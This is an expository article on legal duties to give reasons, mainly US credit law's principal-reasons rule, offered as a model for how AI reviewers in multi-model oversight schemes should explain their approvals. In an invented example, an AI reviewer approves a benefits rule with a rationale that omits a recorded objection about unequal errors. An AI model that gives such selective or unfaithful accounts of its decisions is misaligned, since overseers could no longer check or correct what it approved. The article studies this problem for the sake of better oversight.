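# Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions as precedents for AI approval rationales

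## Duties to give reasons and approvals by AI reviewers

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation to explain why a decision was made. Courts, public agencies and some private firms, notably lenders, owe this duty to the people their decisions affect. It developed for human decision-makers but now also applies to decisions that software makes or helps to make. It is also a possible model for a newer case, in which one AI system approves another AI system's plan.

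The main examples come from three bodies of law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit or unfavourably changes its terms ("adverse action") to state the specific principal reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to a solely automated decision, one made without meaningful human involvement, a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Administrative law requires public authorities to give adequate reasons for many of their decisions, full enough to show a court or an affected person how the authority resolved the main issues.

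None of these duties covers everything a decision-maker does. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, points out that many legal decisions are made without giving reasons: juries return bare verdicts, trial judges answer objections with "sustained" or "overruled", and the US Supreme Court declines to hear thousands of cases a year without explanation. Trials would stall if judges had to explain every ruling on testimony. Where lawmakers and courts require reasons, they have decided that the benefit is worth the delay.

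### Reasons, explanations, justifications and records

Legal writers use "reasons" loosely. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks 2020), an article on classified national-security decisions in the US government, defines reason-giving as "the process of offering justifications for a decision", which treats a reason and a justification as the same thing. This is harmless for many purposes, but it causes problems with automated decisions, which can come with some of the four things a human official usually provides together and lack the others.

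Suppose a city officer refuses someone a taxi licence. The reason is the consideration that led the officer to refuse, such as the applicant's two speeding convictions or a dislike of the applicant's manner. An explanation describes how the result was produced: a clerk ran the name through a database, a filter flagged anyone with two convictions, and the officer confirmed the flag. A justification is an argument that the refusal was right under the licensing code, and a lawyer who never met the officer could write a good one a year later. The record is the material behind all three: the application, the database printout and the interview notes.

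The reason for a decision can differ from the justification given for it, even when nobody means to deceive. Schauer describes the view of the Legal Realists, a school of American legal thought that doubted how far rules decide cases. They held that a judge often sees the preferred outcome immediately and only then searches for law to support it, so the written opinion supports the outcome without describing what caused it. How often this happens is disputed, but Schauer notes that even conventional judges talk of judgments that "will not write", meaning outcomes that seemed right until someone tried to compose the opinion. Such talk makes sense only if the outcome came before the written justification.

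An explanation of how a decision was produced can also differ from the reason for it, and with software the gap may be very wide. A complete trace of the arithmetic inside a large language model (a system trained on text to generate text) would run to billions of operations. It would fully explain how the output came about, but a tenant or a taxi driver could not learn from it why the decision was made.

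The record differs from the other three because it lets an outsider check them. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw 2007), a comparison of US and EU administrative law, reproduces Judge Henry Friendly's list of eleven features of a fair hearing. The list includes the making of a record, a statement of reasons, and the right to a decision based only on the evidence presented. The US Supreme Court linked these three in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about cutting off welfare payments. It held that the official should "state the reasons for his determination and indicate the evidence he relied on", though he need not write a full opinion. Mashaw reads this as a guard against the hearing becoming a charade. Someone who has only the statement of reasons can check whether it is coherent, but needs the record to find out whether it is true and what it leaves out.

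### What the duties are for

The most direct purpose of a duty to give reasons is to let the affected person contest the decision. In *Heylens* (1987), a case about the freedom of workers to take a job in another member state, the European Court of Justice held that an authority must tell the worker why it refused him, so that he can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether going to court is worthwhile. The reasons therefore have to reach him while he can still act on them and be specific enough for him to spot a mistake.

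The same judgment gives a second purpose for the duty, which is to make review possible, since a court cannot check the legality of reasons it has never seen. Mashaw observes that American and European courts are wary of deciding whether an agency's policy is a good one, because that is the agency's business and often technical, so they ask the agency to show its reasoning instead. He calls this the proceduralization of rationality. It lets a reviewer with less expertise than the decider exercise some control, and a person supervising a capable AI system is in roughly that position. However, a reviewing court can end up demanding "reasons and yet more reasons", which Mashaw thinks may seriously impede regulation without any judge intending it.

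A third purpose is to discipline the decider, and Schauer explains how this works. A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol counts in favour of a statin for other patients too, even if something else may outweigh it. Giving a reason therefore creates a presumptive commitment to treat later cases the same way, including cases the decider cannot yet foresee. Some courts write narrow reasons, or none, to avoid this commitment.

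The claim that giving reasons improves decisions rests, for now, more on argument than on measurement. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual expectation that the work of writing reasons and the prospect of being held to account for them make judges more deliberate and keep them closer to legal norms. They note that earlier studies had tested how reason-giving affects judges' cognitive biases, but not how it affects their inclination to deviate from formal legal rules. Stiglitz (2025), in *Empty Reasons?*, likewise finds little observational evidence on whether requirements to give reasons lead officials to pursue the aims a statute sets them.

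The fourth purpose is to inform the public and the politicians who answer to it. Legislators cannot watch every official, but they can require officials to explain themselves to citizens, who will complain when something looks wrong. Mashaw also draws on the sociologist Max Weber to argue that people accept the power of unelected administrators largely because they believe administrators are knowledgeable. The administrators' explanations are the only evidence that they have used this knowledge.

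Mashaw thinks all four purposes miss something. Each makes the right to reasons depend on some other good, such as a hearing or a court's review, so the right lapses when that good is missing. He argues that coercion without reasons treats a person as a "mere object of the law", whether or not she could have used the reasons, and that the right should therefore hold even where no court would hear a challenge. He answers the worry about expense with a line from Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent in a 1972 case about a teacher's job: "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." Schauer's account of the trial judge is a fair reply to Marshall, since explaining a thousand small rulings is a burden even when each has a reason. That reply is much weaker when a machine can write a paragraph in seconds, and the burden shifts to whoever has to read the paragraphs.

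Reasons can serve some of their purposes without a public audience. Deeks argues that secret reasons, which only other officials will read, still improve the quality of decisions and constrain the people who make them, though less robustly than public reasons do. They do little for outside review and nothing for transparency. Many AI systems leave their reasoning in logs that only the operator sees, so secret reasons are the more realistic comparison for them.

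### AI systems that review plans

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler (2023) proposes organising powerful AI for large tasks as a set of separate roles rather than as a single agent that does everything. Some models generate a range of plans, others compare and criticise the plans to help with selection, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps under budgets and deadlines. Further systems monitor the results and prompt revisions. In this arrangement, an AI reviewer is the system that approves or rejects a plan before it is carried out, and its approval rationale is the text explaining why it approved the plan.

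Drexler does not set out a form for reviewers' rationales. He writes that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", but this concerns the proposer's description of its plan. The rest of his design gives reasons to require an explanation from the reviewer too. Humans are supposed to keep directing the whole process, and a person who sees only "approved" lacks the information to do so. A record of what the reviewer expected would also help the monitoring systems detect much sooner that a plan is going wrong. Drexler also stresses that his scheme divides roles and leaves open which systems fill them, so one large model might both propose a plan and review it. Such a reviewer may well share the proposer's blind spots, and a written rationale gives an outsider at least one place to look for them.

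Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the link to law explicitly in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Citing Schauer's "Giving Reasons" (1995), they say that giving reasons serves a practical function, by helping others oversee decisions, and a moral one, by respecting people's autonomy and rationality. They add that it partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents in real time. Agencies, company boards and trustees all have wide discretion and specialised knowledge, and the law deals with this partly by making them explain themselves. Kolt and colleagues think the institutions that require these explanations could be a model for overseeing AI systems that people cannot fully understand. They acknowledge, however, that current methods for getting explanations out of AI systems are often unreliable and often fail to capture why the system produced its output.

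It is unclear whether a model has reasons in the sense that the licensing officer does, and Kolt and colleagues apply such words to AI systems only for ease of exposition. For comparing the laws, it is enough to treat the reason for an AI reviewer's approval as whatever in the plan or its file made the difference to the output. A stated reason is faithful if it identifies that factor.

### An invented example: the housing-benefit rule

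The following case is invented, figures included. A city uses a planning model to propose changes to the way it runs housing benefit, a payment that helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. The model proposes a rule under which the city suspends payment on certain claims while it makes checks. An AI reviewer receives the proposal together with its file and writes:

> Approved. The rule wrongly suspends 2% of claims, saves more than it costs and can be withdrawn within a day.

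The 2% comes from a test on 5,000 past claims, of which the rule wrongly suspended 100. The errors did not fall evenly.

| Claimants in the test | Claims | Wrongly suspended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| All others | 4,800 | 70 | 1.5% |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |

Self-employed people made 4% of the claims but accounted for 30% of the wrongful suspensions, at about ten times the rate of other claimants. Their 15% error rate is hard to see in the overall rate of 2% because the group is so small. It adds only 0.6 percentage points to the total, and other claimants account for the remaining 1.4. A note in the file records an objection to the disparity, but the approval rationale does not mention it.

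The 2% is accurate, which makes the example awkward. The rationale is a thin but recognisable justification, because it gives three considerations that all favour the rule. But those considerations may not be why the reviewer approved it. If the reviewer would have approved the same rule at 6%, or with the test results deleted from the file, the 2% did not affect the decision.

The rationale does not explain how the reviewer handled the note. Three explanations fit its wording equally well, and each calls for a different remedy. The note may never have reached the reviewer, perhaps because software cut off a file that was too long, in which case the input needs repair. It may have been in the input but had no effect on the output, in which case the reviewer or its instructions need to change. Or the reviewer may have weighed the objection, decided in favor of the savings and left the weighing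 out of its text, in which case people need to debate whether the savings are worth it.

Schauer's point about generality also applies to how a rationale is worded. If a 2% error rate is a reason to approve this rule, it is a reason to approve any rule with a 2% error rate, whoever the errors affect. A human official might hesitate to sign that as a policy. An AI reviewer that starts afresh with each plan does not carry that commitment to the next one unless someone keeps its old rationales and compares the new ones with them.

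US law also treats the two kinds of decision in the example, the approval of the rule and each later suspension of a payment, differently. Mashaw explains that the Constitution can require a hearing and reasons when an agency rules on one person's entitlement, but requires neither when the agency makes a general rule, so any duty to explain the rule has to come from statute. A self-employed tenant whose rent money stops might therefore receive a correct reason for her own suspension, that her claim met the criteria for a check. That reason would not include the 15% error rate, because an error rate cannot be calculated from a single claim. The figure exists only in the test of the rule, and the only text about that test written for other people to read gives the average.

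## The specific principal reasons that US credit law requires

A lender that refuses a loan based on a scoring model is in much the same position as the city that suspends a claim. In both cases, software has applied a general formula to one person's file, and that person wants to know what in the file counted against her.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added more forbidden grounds, including race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, for which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible since 2011, sets out what a lender must tell an applicant.

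### Who gets a notice, and when

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. According to Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, the same period applies to adverse action on an incomplete application or an existing account, and a lender that makes a counteroffer has 90 days from making it if the applicant does not accept. The notice of a refusal must be in writing and name the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The first letter can therefore legally omit the reasons, and an applicant who does not ask for them may never learn them.

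Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. It does not include a change that affects all or substantially all of a class of accounts. A bank therefore owes a customer reasons if it worsens the terms of her card alone, but not if it does so for everyone with the same card. This distinction is similar to the one Mashaw describes in constitutional law between a ruling on one person and a general rule. A lender also does not have to explain an approval, because providing the card or the money is sufficient notice.

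The CFPB's official comments on the section rule out some easy ways to avoid it. If someone asks what mortgage she might qualify for, and the lender checks her record and says it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy, that counts as refusing an application. A lender with enough information to decide also cannot give an incomplete form as its reason for refusing.

### What the reasons must contain

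Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". It does not allow a lender to simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Both answers may be true, but they only restate the refusal. An applicant who learns that she scored too low still does not know what to check or change.

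The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system must still disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if there are more than four. The CFPB accepts several methods of identifying those factors.

The most demanding of the comments is a requirement of faithfulness. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refused someone because of her debts cannot give "length of employment" as the reason instead, even if she had only just started her job and the lender could properly have refused her for that. "Considered" is weak by itself, because a lender can consider a factor that makes no difference to the decision, but the requirement that the reasons also be the principal ones excludes such factors.

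A lender must give the actual reason for its decision, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which the lender must name if the scoring system relied on it. Similarly, if a single fact such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

The standard is much less demanding about explanation. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that their residence was too short, but they may not be able to guess whether their car was too old or too new, and the letter need not say. It also need not state how much longer at the same address would have been enough.

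Under other comments, the reasons a lender must give depend on who or what made the decision. If a person decided, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. Many lenders combine a score with human judgment, and then the reasons must come from the component the applicant failed. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, treats scores from 600 to 640 as inconclusive, and has a loan officer review every application that scores 600 or above. An applicant with 580 must get reasons from the scoring system. If the officer refuses an applicant with 700, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score also used the same factors. If the officer refuses an applicant with 620, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

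A language model that reads an application and returns a decision does not fit neatly into this scheme. Regulation B treats credit systems that fail its tests of statistical soundness as "judgmental", which would probably include a language model that nobody had validated in that way. But the comment on judgmental systems refers to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", and there may be no such person when a model decides.

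### Key factors under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

A refused applicant often receives a second list of factors in the same letter. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, to tell the person so. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and its "key factors", which the statute defines as all the relevant elements or reasons that lowered this individual's score, in order of their effect. The list generally stops at four factors, or five if one is the number of enquiries made about the person's report.

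According to the CFPB, a lender does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by sending an applicant the key factors behind her credit score, because the Act requires the reasons for the refusal itself. The difference matters whenever the score did not settle the decision. Suppose an applicant scores 640 because of high card balances and a short credit history, but the lender refuses her because her income is too low for the loan. The key factors would correctly list the balances and the history, but not her income. If she relied on them, she would pay off her cards, apply again and be refused again.

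If a lender refuses an applicant because her credit report shows unpaid debts, it has to give those debts as the reason. Telling her only that it used a credit report is not enough either.

### The purposes in *Fischl*

The CFPB bases its account of the notices' purpose largely on *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.*, a 1983 federal appeals court decision. According to a case summary by Whittemore, the applicant was a 27-year-old homeowner who earned $4,000 a month from two sales jobs and had high ratings with several retailers. He applied for a $12,000 car loan, and the lender obtained a credit report that contained an error.

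The court held that Congress designed the notice provisions to serve the "twin goals of consumer protection and education". By protection it meant that lenders who know they must explain a refusal will be less inclined to discriminate. The 1976 Senate report, which the court and the CFPB both draw on, explains the educational purpose in terms of what applicants can do once they know why a lender refused them. They can improve their position, or correct the mistake if the lender acted on wrong information. Congress also hoped that the notices would improve competition between lenders.

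The rules work best for correcting mistakes. Someone with no unpaid debts who receives a letter citing "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong and roughly where to look. The rules are less useful for teaching people how to qualify, because applicants learn little from a factor given without a direction or an amount. A single letter is even less useful as a check on discrimination. A recent immigrant who reads "length of residence" cannot tell whether the lender applies that factor to everyone, or how many other recent immigrants it has turned away. The rules deter discrimination mainly if someone can collect many letters and compare them with the lender's data.

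### The two circulars on complex models

A lender that uses machine learning may be unable to tell why its own model refused someone. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the lender's duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology it uses. It is no defence that a model is too complicated or opaque to understand, and a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

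Lenders might try to meet the requirement by running a separate explanation method on the model's output afterwards. The CFPB warned in a footnote that such methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Though it appears only in a footnote, the warning is important because an explanation method will normally produce a list of factors whether or not the list is right.

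The second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the CFPB's own sample forms, which offer a checklist of common reasons and a blank space for others. The agency said that a lender that ticks the closest available box breaks the law if that box does not name the factor it actually used. Lenders had some cause to think that ticking a box was enough, because CFPB guidance in the regulation's appendix treats "proper use" of the forms as compliance.

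The 2023 circular also gives examples of how specific a reason should be. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender sees profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or its location. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged a similar practice at CompuCredit, which it said had reduced people's credit after they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

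The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars with the date 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy organisation, the CFPB said that it no longer wanted to issue guidance that adds to the compliance burden and that it was cutting back its enforcement (NCLC, 2025). The agency didn't criticise any particular document and left open the possibility of reissuing some of them.

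The circulars had never bound lenders. The CFPB described them as general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The Act, the regulation and the official comments did not change.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give specific, principal reasons | The Act and section 1002.9(b)(2) | In force |
| Do not rely on internal standards or a failed score | Section 1002.9(b)(2) | In force |
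| Describe the factors actually considered or scored | Official comment on section 1002.9 | In force |
| Do not tick the nearest box if it is not the real reason | Official comment on Appendix C | In force |
| Do not use a model if you cannot identify its reasons accurately | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Do not write "purchasing history" when the type of shop was the reason | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

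The fifth requirement probably survives in substance. It follows from the first and third unless a court finds an exception for complex models, and neither the regulation nor the comments contain one. The sixth is more vulnerable, because a court would have to derive it from the single word "specific" without the CFPB's examples. The withdrawal makes the CFPB less likely to pursue a lender, but state attorneys general, banking regulators and private plaintiffs can still do so.

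### The 2026 amendments and bank supervision

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amends Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. It revises the rules on discouraging applicants, indirect discrimination and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not section 1002.9 or the comments on it. Under one comment in the revised part, lenders must still give notice under that section to anyone they turn away from a special programme. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* criticises the amendments, but also lists adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation they leave unchanged.

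The amendments do make some stated reasons harder to challenge. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no adequate business need for it. The CFPB now interprets the Act as forbidding neutral criteria only when a lender uses them as intentional proxies for a protected characteristic. A lender that denies credit because of "length of residence" must still state that reason accurately. But if that factor excludes far more people of one national origin, an applicant suing under the federal Act would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

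Courts may still strike down the amendments. Advocacy groups had already sued over them when the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another challenge in October 2026, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* notes that no court stayed the amendments before they took effect, and that the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith even if a court later strikes it down.

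In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the federal government's current term for AI. It creates no new requirements, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among the things examiners may consider. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), instant credit decisions are in the highest of the framework's four risk levels, and a person who merely clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the fair-lending risk when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's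 *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### The housing-benefit rationale under the credit standard

None of this law applies to the invented housing-benefit rule, because the city is not lending money, the reviewer approved the plan instead of refusing it, and the rule covers a whole class of claimants at once. The credit standard is still a useful test of how the rationale is written, and the rationale does rather well on it. It gives three specific reasons, and the CFPB thinks a list stops helping only after four. A reviewer that wrote "Approved: the plan meets our criteria" would fail in the same way as a lender that cites its internal standards. The rationale is even more specific than it needs to be, since it gives "2%" where "error rate" would be enough.

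Accuracy is harder to judge. If the 2% error rate made no difference to the approval, it was not a principal reason and the rationale violates the standard. Nobody can tell this from the rationale alone, so the city would have to rerun the reviewer with a different error rate in the file and see whether the decision changed. By the reasoning of the 2022 circular, a city that could not establish what led to its reviewer's decision should not be using that reviewer for this job, which is a much stricter demand than any the standard makes of the text.

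Leaving out the objection, however, does not breach the credit standard, because principal reasons are only the factors that counted towards the outcome. A lender need not tell a refused borrower what counted in her favour, such as a steady job, because that is not why it refused her. Likewise, an approval under this standard need not state what counted against the plan. The note about self-employed claimants was not a reason to approve the rule, so the reviewer can leave it out whether or not it weighed the objection. The standard requires named factors, but not an explanation of how they were weighed against each other or an answer to an objection.

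The rule about combined systems is also hard to apply to approvals. It works for refusals because an applicant usually fails at an identifiable stage. An approved plan has passed every stage, so if the city ran a cost check, a legal check and then the AI reviewer, no failed component can supply the reasons. The nearest equivalent is an inconclusive score, where the reasons must come from both components.

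The standard would be more useful to the tenant whose payment stops. She would otherwise be told that her claim met the criteria for a check, which is the same kind of answer as "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Under the credit rules, the city would have to name the criterion, perhaps irregular monthly income, and she could then send in her accounts.

The key factors disclosed under the Fair Credit Reporting Act come closer to exposing the disparity, because they explain a number. The 2% error rate has a role in the approval similar to that of a credit score in a lending decision. If the reviewer had to list what raised the error rate most, and could include types of claimant, self-employed claims would be an obvious entry.

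## How principal reasons are computed from a scoring model

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor in her record, and the lender refuses her if the total falls below a pass mark. Every factor contributes to the total, so the lender needs a rule for choosing the few that count as principal reasons, but neither the Act nor the regulation supplies one. The Federal Reserve Board, which then administered Regulation B, addressed the question in a 1982 interpretation. The Federal Reserve Board (1985) later proposed to gather its existing interpretations into an official staff commentary, and the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) republished the regulation without adding substantive obligations. The guidance on selecting reasons therefore dates from a time when scoring usually meant adding up points.

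### Two lawful lists from one scorecard

The current comment describes two methods, which both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and identify the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use another method if it produces substantially similar results.

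Suppose a scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 60.

| | Credit history | Card use | Time at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 12 | 18 | 8 | 38 |
| Average of those who just passed | 20 | 24 | 17 | 61 |
| Applicant's gap | 8 | 6 | 9 | 23 |
| Average of all applicants | 27 | 30 | 18 | 75 |
| Applicant's gap | 15 | 12 | 10 | 37 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name time at address and credit history under the first method, but credit history and card use under the second. Both lists are lawful. They differ because people who just passed tend to have weak credit histories, 7 points below the average applicant, but almost average time at address. Compared with them, the applicant's credit history is less unusual, so her recent move ranks higher as a reason. The letter only has to list the factors, so she cannot tell which comparison the lender made.

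Neither method identifies what would have got her approved. If she raised both factors on the first list to the level of applicants who just passed, she would have 55 points and the lender would still refuse her. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the lender to approve her. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter et al., 2017) describes the ideal one as changing as little as possible. For this applicant, it would be some combination of changes worth 22 points.

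### Factors that interact

On a scorecard, a given time at address earns the same points whatever the rest of the record looks like. Many machine-learning models have no such fixed points, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 10% for an applicant with neither a short credit history nor high card use, 20% with only the short history, 14% with only the high card use, and 40% with both. Having both adds 30 percentage points of risk. The short history accounts for 10 of those points if it is counted first, but 26 if it is counted after the high card use.

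The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, averages over these orders. For a factor $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ factors, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the values of a reference applicant, called the baseline. The bracket gives what factor $i$ adds once the factors in $S$ are in place, and the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those factors come before $i$. With two factors there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

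$$\phi_{\text{history}}=\tfrac12(20-10)+\tfrac12(40-14)=18$$

$$\phi_{\text{card use}}=\tfrac12(14-10)+\tfrac12(40-20)=12$$

The two values add up to the full 30 points, as Shapley values always do. On its own, one problem would add 10 points and the other 4. The remaining 16 points appear only when both problems are present, and the formula gives 8 to each.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022), a proposal from a US bank, applies this calculation to credit refusals. The lender compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and gives the factors with the largest values as its reasons.

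Splitting a joint effect equally avoids counting it twice, but it can also push an important factor off the list of reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short history and high card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a two-reason letter names the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the history or the card use would remove 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the credit bureau had misreported the card balance, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

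Factors can't always be ranked by how much the risk would fall if each were corrected alone. Suppose a model imposes one penalty for having either of two problems, and an applicant has both. Correcting one problem leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either. Regulation B requires the principal reasons but does not specify how to divide an effect that two factors produce jointly.

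### How the baseline changes the answer

The worked example used an applicant with neither problem as the baseline. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%, applicants with only one of the two problems are also approved, and any of them could reasonably serve as the baseline instead.

| Reference applicant | Reference risk | Due to short history | Due to high card use |
|---|---|---|---|
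| Neither problem | 10% | 18 | 12 |
| High card use only | 14% | 26 | 0 |
| Short history only | 20% | 0 | 20 |

A factor that is the same for the applicant and the reference cannot explain the difference between their scores, so none of the difference is attributed to it. The main reason changes from history to card use across the three rows, even though the model and the applicant stay the same.

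Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cutoff. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and the first of the two official methods already uses people who only just passed as its reference. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, though their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each factor. In the table, the reference closest to the cutoff is the person with a short history only, so the letter would name card use alone. That is sound advice on how to qualify, but it would not help an applicant whose history looks short because of a clerical error.

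The choice matters often enough to be a concern, at least in simulated data. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) generated credit records from their own risk formula, so they knew every applicant's true risk. In each of five runs, they trained a model made of many small decision trees on 100,000 records, set a cutoff that refused the riskiest 20%, and examined 400 refused applicants. They compared each one with 50 applicants who barely passed and calculated exact Shapley values for six groups of factors.

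Switching the comparison group from 50 random near-passers to the 50 most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. A lender with an accurate model and correctly calculated values could therefore still send about a third of its refused applicants a different main reason depending on whom it compared them with. The 32% comes from one artificial population with interactions built into it, so a real lender's figure could be higher or lower.

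Sudjianto and Burakov work through one of the most extreme cases, an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of her card limit. The random near-passers also used 53% on average, so card use didn't count against her and missed payments were the first reason. The similar near-passers had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the first reason.

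Regulation B allows a letter to name a factor without giving its direction, which could mislead the applicant in the same case. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, but the age of her file was the second-largest contribution to her refusal when she was compared with the random near-passers. This is because the simulated formula assigns less risk to a young file when card use is high. A letter that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would almost certainly lead her to think her history was too short.

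### Whether the methods find a model's real drivers

Simulations use invented applicants, and the true answer is known. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school, is the main independent test of explanation tools on real lending data. It covered tools from seven companies and three open-source tools. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single applicant. SHAP approximates Shapley values, since calculating them exactly takes too long when a model has hundreds of inputs. Permutation importance shuffles one factor's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses. LIME and SHAP are the kind of after-the-fact approximation that the CFPB warned lenders to validate.

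The companies applied their tools to the same four models, ranging from a traditional logistic regression to a neural network using hundreds of credit-report features. Four companies also supplied their own models. The data came from a major credit bureau's nationally representative sample of consumers and covered 2009 to 2017.

Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's refusals, so the researchers tested the explanation tools indirectly. They checked whether other applicants who resembled the refused person on the features a tool named were also likely to be refused. They also changed the named features in the applicant's favour and checked whether this lowered her predicted risk more than changing random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones. Some tools passed both tests on both simple and complex models, while others did no better than choosing features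 at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models. An applicant would not notice a poor tool, because a letter based on near-random features looks like any other.

The good tools mostly agreed. Their disagreements often arose because the complex models split one matter into several features, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Grouping related features removed most of the disagreement. This is reassuring for letters, which use broad phrases anyway.

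They also asked whether a refused applicant could feasibly gain approval within a year by changing the named features. Changing only a few features was unlikely to be enough, even with the best tools. The scorecard applicant at 55 points faced the same difficulty. Changing wider groups of related features could offer a plausible route.

These results show that some tools beat chance, but not that they found the most important features. The credit bureau also required the researchers to mask the descriptions of some features, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender turns hundreds of features into perhaps four phrases. The letter could therefore be wrong even if the tool passed every test in the study.

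The tests can conflict. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the named factors and measures how much of the model's result remains. Another, comprehensiveness, removes the named factors and measures how far the result falls. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two, along with a third common test, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The either-or penalty is an example. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for a missed payment or a bankruptcy, with nothing extra for both, and 6 points for frequent enquiries. An applicant with all three problems scores 16. Keeping only the missed payment preserves 10 points and keeping only the enquiries preserves 6, so the missed payment is the better explanation under sufficiency. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, because the bankruptcy still triggers the penalty, while removing the enquiries takes off 6 points,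 so the enquiries are the better explanation under comprehensiveness.

Neither test is mistaken, because they measure different relations between a factor and a result, and "principal reason" could mean either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating an explanation must justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose.

### The hidden assumptions in a list of factors

A list of principal reasons can correctly name the factors that most affected a model's score and still be of little use to the person who receives it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that both kinds of explanation rely on assumptions that people rarely state or defend.

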